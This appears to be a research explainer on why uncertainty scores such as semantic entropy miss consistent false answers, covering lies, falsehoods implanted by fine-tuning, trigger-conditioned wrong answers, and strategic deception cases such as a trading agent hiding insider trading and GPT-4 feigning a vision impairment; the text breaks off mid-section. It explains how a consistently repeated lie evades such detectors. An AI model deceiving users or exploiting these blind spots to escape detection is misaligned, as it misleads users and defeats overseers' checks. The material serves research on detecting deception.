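# Why uncertainty scores miss lies and implanted falsehoods in language models

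## How repeated sampling is used to detect false answers

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. So the same question asked twice can get two different answers. Often only the wording differs, but sometimes the content does too.

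To look for false answers without checking an outside source, researchers ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. They treat disagreement in meaning as a warning that the answer may be false. This method, called consistency-based detection, produces an uncertainty score, which is any number computed from a model's outputs or output probabilities that is meant to measure how unsure the model is of an answer.

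Repeated sampling is well suited to detecting false answers that vary from sample to sample. A model that lacks a fact will often produce a fluent guess anyway, and its next guess will probably be different. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues call these arbitrary false answers confabulations. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The method works poorly when a model gives the same false answer on nearly every sample, perhaps because it is lying for a purpose or because someone has trained it on a falsehood.

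### Computing semantic entropy

The best-known score of this kind is semantic entropy. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring this spread, because otherwise "Paris" and "It's Paris" would misleadingly count as two outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. They also sampled one answer at temperature 0.1, which favours the most likely tokens, and marked that answer right or wrong.

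The program then groups the answers, putting two together if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true as well. A second language model judges whether they do. Its input includes the question, because the word "Paris" entails nothing on its own. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

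Each group then gets a probability. In the simpler version, called discrete semantic entropy, this is the group's share of the samples, so a group with four of ten answers gets 0.4. The paper's main version adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well, and the discrete one needs only the text of the answers.

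The last step is the entropy formula, where *p* is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all groups:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of four, three, two and one. The four terms are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, so H is 1.28 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If all ten fall into one group, *p* is 1, its logarithm is 0, and H is 0. Other divisions of ten samples give the following values of H:

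| Sizes of the groups | H in nats |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The uncertainty calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so ten samples score 0 whether they all name KRAS G12D or all name KRAS G12C.

Grouping is the step most open to mistakes. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate groups, so a harmless difference in detail raised the uncertainty score. Grouping answers that differ in meaning wrongly lowers the score. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford research group OATML that accompanies the paper, describes a case where the program merged "brain" and "central nervous system", although the question was which of them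 encephalitis inflames. According to the post, the whole method takes roughly ten times as much computing as a plain answer.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ by covering different parts of that person's life. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split the text into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers per question, computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim, and averaged the results over the questions.

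### Other uncertainty scores

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had earlier proposed SelfCheckGPT, which counts contradictions instead of forming groups. It checks each sentence of a main response against further samples, twenty in their experiments. In one variant, a classifier estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, and the score is the average of these probabilities. In another, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and these values are also averaged, so a sentence that fifteen of twenty samples fail to support would score 0.75. Like discrete semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT uses only text.

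Manakul and colleagues score a sentence using its token probabilities. They take either the average of −log *p* over its tokens or the largest single value, which corresponds to the least likely token. In their example, a model will put most of its probability on "footballer" after "Lionel Messi is a", but will spread it over many professions after "John Smith is a". The score can be computed from a single answer, but a token can be improbable merely because the model had several good ways to phrase the same fact.

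P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study by the AI company Anthropic. The model first answers a question. It then receives the question again together with its proposed answer and must choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A)", so the score reads a verdict on the answer, where token probability reads the answer itself. Kadavath and colleagues found that the verdicts on short answers improved when the prompt also listed five of the model's own samples. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) typically lay close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. (A score is well calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the answers that get a score of 70% are correct.)

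Stated confidence, or the model's reported belief, is how likely the model says its answer is to be true when asked. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a band of ten percentage points. *DirEAG* (2026) reviews the research on stated confidence and concludes that it carries useful information but is not a calibrated probability by default. Studies comparing it with token probability disagree about which is better. One possible reason, according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), is that the choice of measurement can change which looks better, even on identical answers.

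Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT depend on differences between samples. Token probability, P(True) and stated confidence do not, so in principle any of these three could flag an answer that is the same in every sample.

### The 2024 results and their stated scope

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic. They used open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The main measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.790, P(True) 0.698, entropy without grouping by meaning 0.691, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations) 0.687.

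Farquhar and colleagues target a narrower problem than the word "hallucination" in their paper's title suggests. They distinguish confabulation from three other sources of false answers: a model that is "consistently wrong as a result of being trained on erroneous data", a model that "'lies' in pursuit of a reward", and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. They write that these produce a similar symptom through different mechanisms and need separate treatment. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's press release, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The OATML post also lists "deliberate" deception among the things semantic entropy will miss. Karin Verspoor, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American's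 *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* that it "only covers one little corner of this space".

The tests counted every wrong answer as an error, whatever its cause, which is why Farquhar and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on how well the method finds confabulations. They also inferred that arbitrary errors must have been a large share of the total, since a detector of arbitrary errors did so well on errors in general. That seems right for the test they ran, but they had withheld the source passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. Without the passage, a model has to rely on memory or guess, and the method is good at finding guesses. The 0.790 therefore describes 2023 models under conditions that favoured confabulation.

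### Use in 2025 and 2026

Semantic entropy has since become a standard method. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that compares hallucination detectors, includes it with the original grouping rule. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies it to each claim, sorting 25 samples by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which aim to provide a similar signal with less computation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends the method as a "safety gate" in clinical workflows.

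Some of this later work draws a stronger conclusion from a low score than the 2024 paper did. *HalluScan* (2026), another benchmark, uses the discrete formula and explains that low entropy means the answers converge on one meaning, "suggesting factual grounding". The convergence follows from the formula, but it suggests factual grounding only if a model's consistent answers are usually correct. How often they are correct depends on the model and the questions.

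*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen detection methods on seven datasets, mostly with ten samples per question. On OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the standard form of semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, so it did no better than guessing on several datasets. Semantic entropy is exactly 0 when all of a question's samples fall into one group. This happened for 39% to 99% of the questions that drew a hallucinated answer, depending on the dataset, with the lowest share on a set of ambiguous trivia questions and the highest on summaries of financial texts.

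Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) instead of checking entailment, as the 2024 test did. Two financial summaries that differ in a single figure can have nearly the same embedding, so part of the 99% may reflect coarse grouping rather than consistent answers. Their own results suggest this, since a variant that uses the degree of similarity directly, without grouping answers, scored 0.75 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, compared with 0.49 for the standard form.

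*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered reading-comprehension questions, about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. No method of grouping the answers could have detected these errors, because the samples did not differ. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is unsure, but this only helps if the model is unsure when it is wrong.

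Pawar and colleagues add token probabilities to the comparison of meanings. When all the sampled answers had the same meaning, an uncertainty score based on token probabilities was typically higher for hallucinated answers than for sound ones on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers in these cases still scored as more certain than the median sound answer. The researchers in these experiments did not try to make a model lie or implant a falsehood, so the repeated errors arose from ordinary use.

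*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses "confabulation" for errors that recur under every phrasing of a question. This is the opposite of the word's meaning in this report and in the Nature paper, which Yarin Gal also co-wrote.

### Lies, implanted beliefs and conditioned responses

A stable false answer can have very different origins, and three of them need separate names.

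A model lies when it states something it believes to be false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, add that the speaker must intend the listener to accept the statement. Their benchmark pressures a model to misstate a fact and separately asks about the same fact neutrally. One of its facts is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model has lied if it gives that figure in answer to a neutral question but writes in a press statement that the rate was below 5%.

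An implanted belief is a falsehood that training or editing has made a model treat as true. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) can implant one by training the model further on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Researchers made 25 such models for *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), training each on 10,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that assumed one particular claim. A model that repeats an implanted falsehood because it now treats it as true is mistaken rather than lying.

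A conditioned response is a false output learned as a reflex, with no sign that the model holds any belief about it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. Her name is a trigger, a feature of the prompt that switches on a trained behaviour. Smith and colleagues compare this to an opossum playing dead, and contrast both with a poker player, whose bluff depends on what the opponent is likely to think. To tell the two kinds of behaviour apart, they suggest varying the situation, especially what the model has been led to believe, and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. All three definitions depend on what a model believes, which is hard to verify from outside.

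*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a lie as a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit, whatever the speaker believes. Farquhar and colleagues cite this paper for models that "lie" in pursuit of a reward, a category they set aside. That category is therefore wider than lying in the sense used here, and it could also include some conditioned responses.

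### Reliability, truthfulness and honesty

Evans and colleagues also supply a distinction that the rest of the subject depends on. An AI system is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it believes what it says. To check truthfulness one compares the statement with the world, and to check honesty one compares it with the belief. Reliability, in the sense of giving the same answer each time, involves neither comparison. It is a relation between one answer and the next, and it is the only one of these properties that repeated sampling measures directly. (Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" more loosely, as an umbrella term that includes both truthfulness and calibration.)

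Semantic entropy is 0 when a model repeats the same false answer on every sample, whether the falsehood was implanted or the model is lying. The model is reliable but not truthful in both cases, and dishonest only in the second.

Measurements also show a difference between truthfulness and honesty. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

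## Why a stable false answer scores like a true one

Suppose two models are asked for the capital of France. The first answers "Paris" in 98% of samples and "Lyon" in the other 2%, and the second does the reverse. Both have a semantic entropy of −0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02, or 0.098 nats, though the second is nearly always wrong.

This relabelling argument applies to every score that depends only on the groups' shares (here 0.98 and 0.02), because renaming the groups doesn't change them. If the remaining 2% were split evenly between Lyon and Marseille, the entropy would be 0.112 nats, and swapping Paris and Lyon still wouldn't change it. If a test paired every right answer with a wrong one made by such a swap, right and wrong answers would get the same scores, so any score of this kind would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

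The argument assumes that the score uses no outside knowledge that distinguishes "Paris" from "Lyon". Discrete semantic entropy meets this condition as long as the model that groups the answers treats both names alike. Token probability and P(True) depend on more than how often each answer appears, but they also stay the same if the swap is thorough, so that the second model gives "Lyon" the token probabilities and P(True) that the first gives "Paris". An incomplete swap leaves inconsistencies to detect. For example, a model might answer "Lyon" but give that answer a low P(True), or still place the French parliament in Paris.

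Outside knowledge can come from a reference text, from answers that people have marked right or wrong, or from a second model that doesn't share the error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried a second model in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They studied "self-consistent errors", in which a model's greedy answer (produced by always picking the most likely token) is false and all 15 sampled answers have the same meaning. Different models seldom shared these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one.

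So they gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its output with that of a probe on the first model. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC for self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Both probes were trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so the detector used outside knowledge from the labels as well as from the second model. A falsehood that both models learned from the same web pages would be harder to catch this way.

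### How training produces concentration

A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text. Training adjusts its weights to lower the cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Take a sentence that the training text completes with a false answer in a share *f* of cases and with the true answer in the rest. If the model gives the false answer probability *p*, the average loss is

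L(*p*) = −*f* ln *p* − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *p*)

The derivative, −*f*/*p* + (1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only at *p* = *f*, where the loss is lowest. A model that minimises this loss therefore reproduces the frequencies in its data, regardless of which answer is true. If 95% of the text gives the false answer, a model that gives the false answer 95% of the time has a loss of 0.20 nats, while one that gives the true answer 95% of the time has a loss of 2.85 nats.

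Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions. They say larger models probably won't solve this, because the problem lies in the training objective, not the model's capabilities.

Real training only approximates the formula. The relevant frequencies depend on the prompt, since a question worded like an exam may call up different text from one worded like a forum post. The model also generalises from related facts. Developers then usually train it further on human ratings. This can favour true answers, but only where the raters can tell which answers are true, as Burns and colleagues point out.

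With two possible answers, the entropy of the model's output traces a symmetrical hump as the false share grows. It starts at 0 when the model never gives the false answer, reaches 0.33 nats at a false share of 10% and 0.56 at 25%, and peaks at 0.69 when the two answers are equally common. Then it falls through the same values: 0.56 at 75%, 0.33 at 90%, 0.20 at 95% and 0.098 at 98%. A half-learned falsehood therefore looks uncertain and a fully learned one does not. (Poisoning experiments have measured how many false documents it takes to move a model along this curve.)

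Raised entropy in a model trained on a falsehood may only mean that training stopped too early. Training on more of the same documents could remove this warning sign while making the model give the false answer more consistently.

### More samples and lower temperatures

Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the same number. With ten samples, the model that answers "Paris" 98% of the time has an 82% chance of giving ten identical answers, which score 0, and a 17% chance of giving one answer that differs from the rest, which scores 0.33. The average score over many sets of ten is about 0.06. As the number of samples grows, the score approaches 0.098 for both this model and the one that answers "Lyon".

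Drawing more samples makes a rare answer more likely to appear. If a model gives the true answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it in 60% of cases and a hundred samples in fewer than 1%. But the score still doesn't show which answer is true, and if the model is usually right, the rare answer is usually wrong.

Lowering the sampling temperature makes the less likely answer appear in fewer samples. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. If a single token decides between two answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the squares are 0.49 and 0.09, and rescaling raises the more likely answer's share from 70% to 84%. The entropy drops from 0.61 to 0.43 nats, although the model hasn't changed. At temperature 0.1, the more likely answer would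 make up 99.98% of the samples.

Lowering the temperature has a larger effect on unanimity. Suppose a model gives a false answer 90% of the time at temperature 1. Fifteen samples will all agree on that answer in 21% of cases at temperature 1, but in 83% of cases at temperature 0.5. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, so some of their self-consistent errors probably would not have been unanimous at temperature 1.

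### Errors nobody planted

The same pattern appears in false answers that models picked up from ordinary training. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed semantic entropy on it from five samples per question. The average was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and the AUROC was 0.58. With only two possible answers, an entropy of 0.115 would mean giving one of them about 97.5% of the time. The wrong answers were slightly less stable on average than the right ones, but the scores overlapped too much to separate them well.

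The sampling settings partly explain this. Cho and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. Both choices make uncommon answers rarer, so plain sampling at temperature 1 might have shown a wider gap. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models, from the very small GPT-2 to two with about 7 billion parameters.

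P(True) also failed on these questions. With the same prompt template, its AUROC for Qwen2-7B was 0.48 on TruthfulQA but 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets covering science, common sense and fact checking. (Another comparison in the same paper gives 0.64 on TruthfulQA, which is still weak.) The high scores on ordinary questions suggest that the method was working and that the misconceptions caused the low score on TruthfulQA. A model that has absorbed a misconception tends both to give it as an answer and to judge it true, as in the thorough swap of Paris and Lyon.

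Tan and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, using science and trivia questions. For each model they built two test sets with the same right answers. The wrong answers in one set were all self-consistent errors, while those in the other all varied between samples. The ranges below cover four models and both subjects.

| Method | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, errors that vary |
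|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost by definition. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed, while the samples for some correct answers varied, so the score did worse than guessing. The other rows are more informative because those methods don't compare samples. Token probability did little better than guessing, so the model was typically about as confident in these errors as in its correct answers. The probe also lost accuracy, even though it was trained on labeled answers.

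*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all of a model's sampled answers to a question agree in meaning, they are wrong nearly half the time. The paper contrasts a question on a topic that is common in the training data with one on a topic that is rare. The samples may agree on both, even if the second answer is false. The model lacks knowledge of the rare topic, so some other measurement might still reveal the gap. A falsehood repeated throughout the training data would instead look like the common topic.

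### The blindness test on long answers

In a long answer, each claim becomes part of the text the model continues from. *Reliability Scales Inversely* tested whether semantic entropy catches false claims that follow an earlier false claim. Its author, Kushal Chakrabarti, used answers that four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, gave to general-knowledge prompts. Claude, another language model, split the answers into single claims and searched the web for evidence for each. Chakrabarti then compared the first unsupported claim in an answer with the unsupported claims directly after it.

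Semantic entropy averaged 0.26 to 0.37 nats on the first unsupported claims, depending on the model, and 0.17 to 0.26 nats on later ones. The drop within each model was 28% to 34%. There were 10,900 later claims and 2,858 first ones, so the score was lower on average for the group that contained most of the unsupported claims.

According to Chakrabarti, a model is uncertain when it first makes something up but not when it continues from there. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the next token rose from 0.57 nats just before the first false claim to 1.39 at its start, then fell back to about 0.63. The excess entropy halved in less than one token. Once the invented detail is in the text, fluent sentences that build on it are easy to predict. Disagreement with a larger Qwen model took 2.5 to 4.6 tokens to halve, depending on the model and the measure. In answers that mixed true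 and false claims, a false claim made the next one more likely to be false, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest of the four models and 1.71 in the largest.

The paper also has a mathematical argument that reaches the relabelling conclusion by another route. It takes a stronger model as a reference and defines, for each possible next token *x*,

δ(*x*) = ln *p*<sub>M</sub>(*x*) − ln *p*<sub>O</sub>(*x*)

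where *p*<sub>M</sub> is the probability from the model under test and *p*<sub>O</sub> the probability from the reference model. The mean of δ² is the square of the mean of δ plus the variance of δ. The mean of δ equals a cross-entropy between the two models minus the entropy of the tested model, and this last entropy is the only part that one can compute without the reference. The variance depends on the reference model's probability for every token considered. A detector that uses only the tested model's own probabilities therefore can't measure it, and Chakrabarti concludes that black-box detectors "must cheaply carry an external referent".

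This evidence doesn't justify calling semantic entropy blind, since the scores fell by only about a third. The test compared false claims with other false claims, so it doesn't show how well the score separates false claims from true ones, and the paper doesn't claim to have a better detector. The scores may also be low because many of the 25 samples, which were fresh answers to the original prompt, didn't mention the claim at all. Samples that all leave a detail out get the same low score as samples that all repeat it. If 24 samples are neutral about a claim and one supports it, the entropy is 0.17 nats, which is about the average for the largest model's later claims. Claude produced the labels, and Chakrabarti notes that no person has spot-checked them yet.

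### Logical consistency and truth

Another possibility is to look for truth inside the model, using a stricter kind of consistency than agreement between samples. Burns and colleagues proposed this in a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. A probe converts the model's activations on each statement into a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for yes and *p*⁻ for no. Training the probe needs no correct answers. It only minimises the sum of two penalties:

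[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first penalty is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total penalty of 0.01, and two values of 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

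In early tests on ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias towards one answer. The tests also included misleading prompts containing wrongly answered questions. These had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the desired behaviour for detecting lies, because the reading of the model's internal state stayed accurate when its output became less accurate.

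Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can meet both conditions without tracking truth. Any feature *h* that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, gives a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two values always add up to one and the smaller is always 0, so both penalties are 0. A second theorem shows that any probe's verdicts can be reversed on any chosen set of questions without changing the loss, by replacing *p* with 1 − *p* for both statements on those questions. This result holds for a corrected version of the loss formula that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. It is the same relabelling argument as before, applied to activations one question at a time.

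The theorems prove that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers tested this with experiments. In one, which used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. In another, each prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the content of the review.

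A third experiment is closer to a systematic falsehood. In the prompt's examples, Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she mislabeled texts about companies because she "doesn't like capitalism". Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic, so the failure isn't inevitable.

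It's also unclear what the probes detected in the experiment with Alice's stated opinions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the two uses of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched, without representing anyone's beliefs. CCS sometimes finds something related to truth even among misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85 for CCS on their two larger models, but only 0.54 and 0.61 on two versions of GPT-2. The method seems to find whichever suitable feature is most prominent in the activations, and although that feature may be truth, low loss isn't evidence that it is.

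### The errors these scores still catch

The relabelling argument describes how a false answer could get the same score as a correct one, but such false answers are often rare in practice. On well-documented subjects, most text gives the right answer, such as Paris for the capital of France. A model therefore tends to concentrate its probability on that answer, and a low uncertainty score can still be evidence that an answer is right. Misconceptions and planted falsehoods are the exceptions, because plenty of text gives the wrong answer.

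Semantic entropy also does well on errors that vary, which it was designed to detect. In tests by Tan and colleagues, its AUROC on these errors was at least 0.82, higher than that of P(True) or token probability in every case, and it required no labeled answers.

Uncertainty scores may catch a smaller share of errors as models grow. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied across repeated answers were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Tan and colleagues suspect that self-consistent errors come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, and they suggest controlled experiments to find out.

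## Strategic lies: when they repeat and when they vary

A model can also repeat a falsehood when it has the correct information. Suppose a car dealer tells its chatbot in the prompt that a used car was once in a crash and that the chatbot must sell it at full price. A buyer asks whether the car has ever been in an accident. The only false answer that helps the sale is "no". If the model lies in every sample, it answers "no" each time, and semantic entropy is 0.

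The samples are generated independently, but they agree because they all start from the same prompt. The prompt gives the model a goal, and only one falsehood serves that goal.

A model told only to answer wrongly has more answers to choose from. Asked for the capital of France, it could name Lyon, Marseille, Nice, Berlin or Rome. If these five are equally likely, the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. (Ten samples rarely split evenly between five answers, so the score from ten samples would average about 1.38.) Repeated sampling would easily flag this lie.

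### Whether to lie, and which lie to tell

Samples from a lying model can differ in two ways: some may be honest, and the lies may not match. If the model lies with probability ℓ and otherwise gives the true answer, the entropy is

H = *h*(ℓ) + ℓ*H*<sub>lie</sub>

where *h*(ℓ) = −ℓ ln ℓ − (1 − ℓ) ln(1 − ℓ) measures the variation between lying and telling the truth, and *H*<sub>lie</sub> is the entropy among the lies alone. A few cases, in nats:

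| | One false answer | Five equally likely false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in every sample | 0 | 1.61 |
| Lies in 70% of samples | 0.61 | 1.74 |

The score is near 0 only if the model lies nearly every time and nearly always tells the same lie.

A goal can leave the model with several lies to choose from. Suppose the buyer also asks why one door has newer paint. The goal rules out the true reason, but a scratch, a hailstorm or a faded panel would each work as an excuse, so the model might invent a different one each time. It would repeat the same excuse if the prompt supplied a cover story or if its training examples always gave that excuse.

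Some freely chosen lies also repeat. Wrong answers are rarely equally likely, so a model told to answer wrongly might name Lyon as the capital of France almost every time. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer. The uncertainty score depends on how many false answers have a real chance of appearing, whatever the reason for the lie.

Measures of how often a model lies don't capture whether its lies repeat or vary. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) covers both explicit instructions to mislead and prompts that only make lying useful, such as telling the model to act as a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. It defines the probability of lying as one minus the probability of a true answer under such a prompt. A model that always gives the false answer "Lyon" and a model that picks among five wrong cities would both score 1.

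### The insider-trading case

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls deception strategic if there is evidence that a system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. In its example, a chatbot tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The chatbot may lack accurate information, may have learned that agreeing with users earns good ratings, or may have an objective that the false claim serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The claim is the same in all three cases, and the chatbot could repeat it equally consistently in each when asked again.

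One documented example of strategic deception is a 2023 experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which a simulated trading agent traded on inside information and then covered it up. In this kind of cover-up, the agent always has to leave out the inside information, because mentioning it would expose the insider trading, but the reason it gives for the trade can vary. It could cite a rising price, a promising forecast or a wish to diversify.

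Semantic entropy would be high if the agent gave a different excuse each time, and low if one excuse was much more plausible than the rest. If the agent were asked a direct question, such as "Did you have inside information?", only the false answer "no" would keep the cover-up going. The same agent could therefore score high on one question and 0 on another while lying in both answers.

Shi and colleagues also cite GPT-4's false claim to have a vision impairment, which it made to get a person's help with a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots). Here too, the model couldn't have told the truth and still reached its goal, but it could have given a different excuse.

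### Deception that nobody requested

In many experiments, researchers tell the model to deceive, so the results may be a poor guide to what a model does when lying is merely useful. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two situations in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt contained a scenario, a true fact, and a question about that fact. Some prompts included an instruction to deceive, while others included only an incentive. A second language model scored the responses from 0 to 100 for fabrication (stating something false) and for omission (leaving out relevant truth).

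| | Mean fabrication score | Mean omission score |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive only | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Instruction to deceive | 92.8 | 80.2 |
| Instruction to be honest | 0.0 | 1.1 |

With only an incentive, the model rarely made things up but often left out facts. Repeated sampling would miss an omission if every answer left out the same fact. The omission score may be somewhat too high, because the judge sometimes penalised answers for leaving out details the user didn't need. The results also come from a single model and from scenarios that another language model wrote.

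Instructed and unrequested deception also left different internal traces. Luikham trained a probe on instructed responses to sort them into fabrications, omissions and honest answers. On unrequested deception, it recognised only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. A simpler probe that only separated honest from deceptive responses reached a balanced accuracy of 89%, so the two kinds of deception have something in common.

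Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omission.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) looked for deception in prompts that contain no instruction or incentive to deceive. The researchers gave 16 models lists of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. In some lists a link was missing, so the correct answer was no. They then asked about a shorter stretch of the same chain that included the gap. Their "deceptive behaviour" score is the probability that a model gets the long question wrong and the short one right.

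A second score, "deceptive intention", measures whether the model is more accurate on complete chains or on broken ones. Most of the models that Wu and colleagues discuss individually tended to claim connections that didn't exist, while OpenAI's o3-mini tended to deny connections that did. For most models both scores rose as the chains got longer, and models that scored high on one tended to score high on the other (rank correlation above 0.69).

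Wu and colleagues say that neither score proves deception by itself, but that high values on both are strong evidence of it. That seems too strong, because a model could score high on both without contradicting anything it believed. For example, it might assume that a path exists whenever a chain is too long to follow, and would then do badly on long broken chains and well on short ones.

The paper illustrates the intended difference with a question about who made the first commercial microprocessor. An imagined deceiver says "Intel" when asked neutrally, but says "AMD" in all three rounds to a user who claims to be a loyal AMD customer. An imagined guesser names a different company each time. The experiment can't show whether real models behave like this deceiver, because its yes-or-no questions each allow only one false answer.

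### Does a model make the same choice twice?

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how stable the choice to deceive is. They gave everyday dilemmas, each with an honest option and a deceptive one, to models including several from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000.

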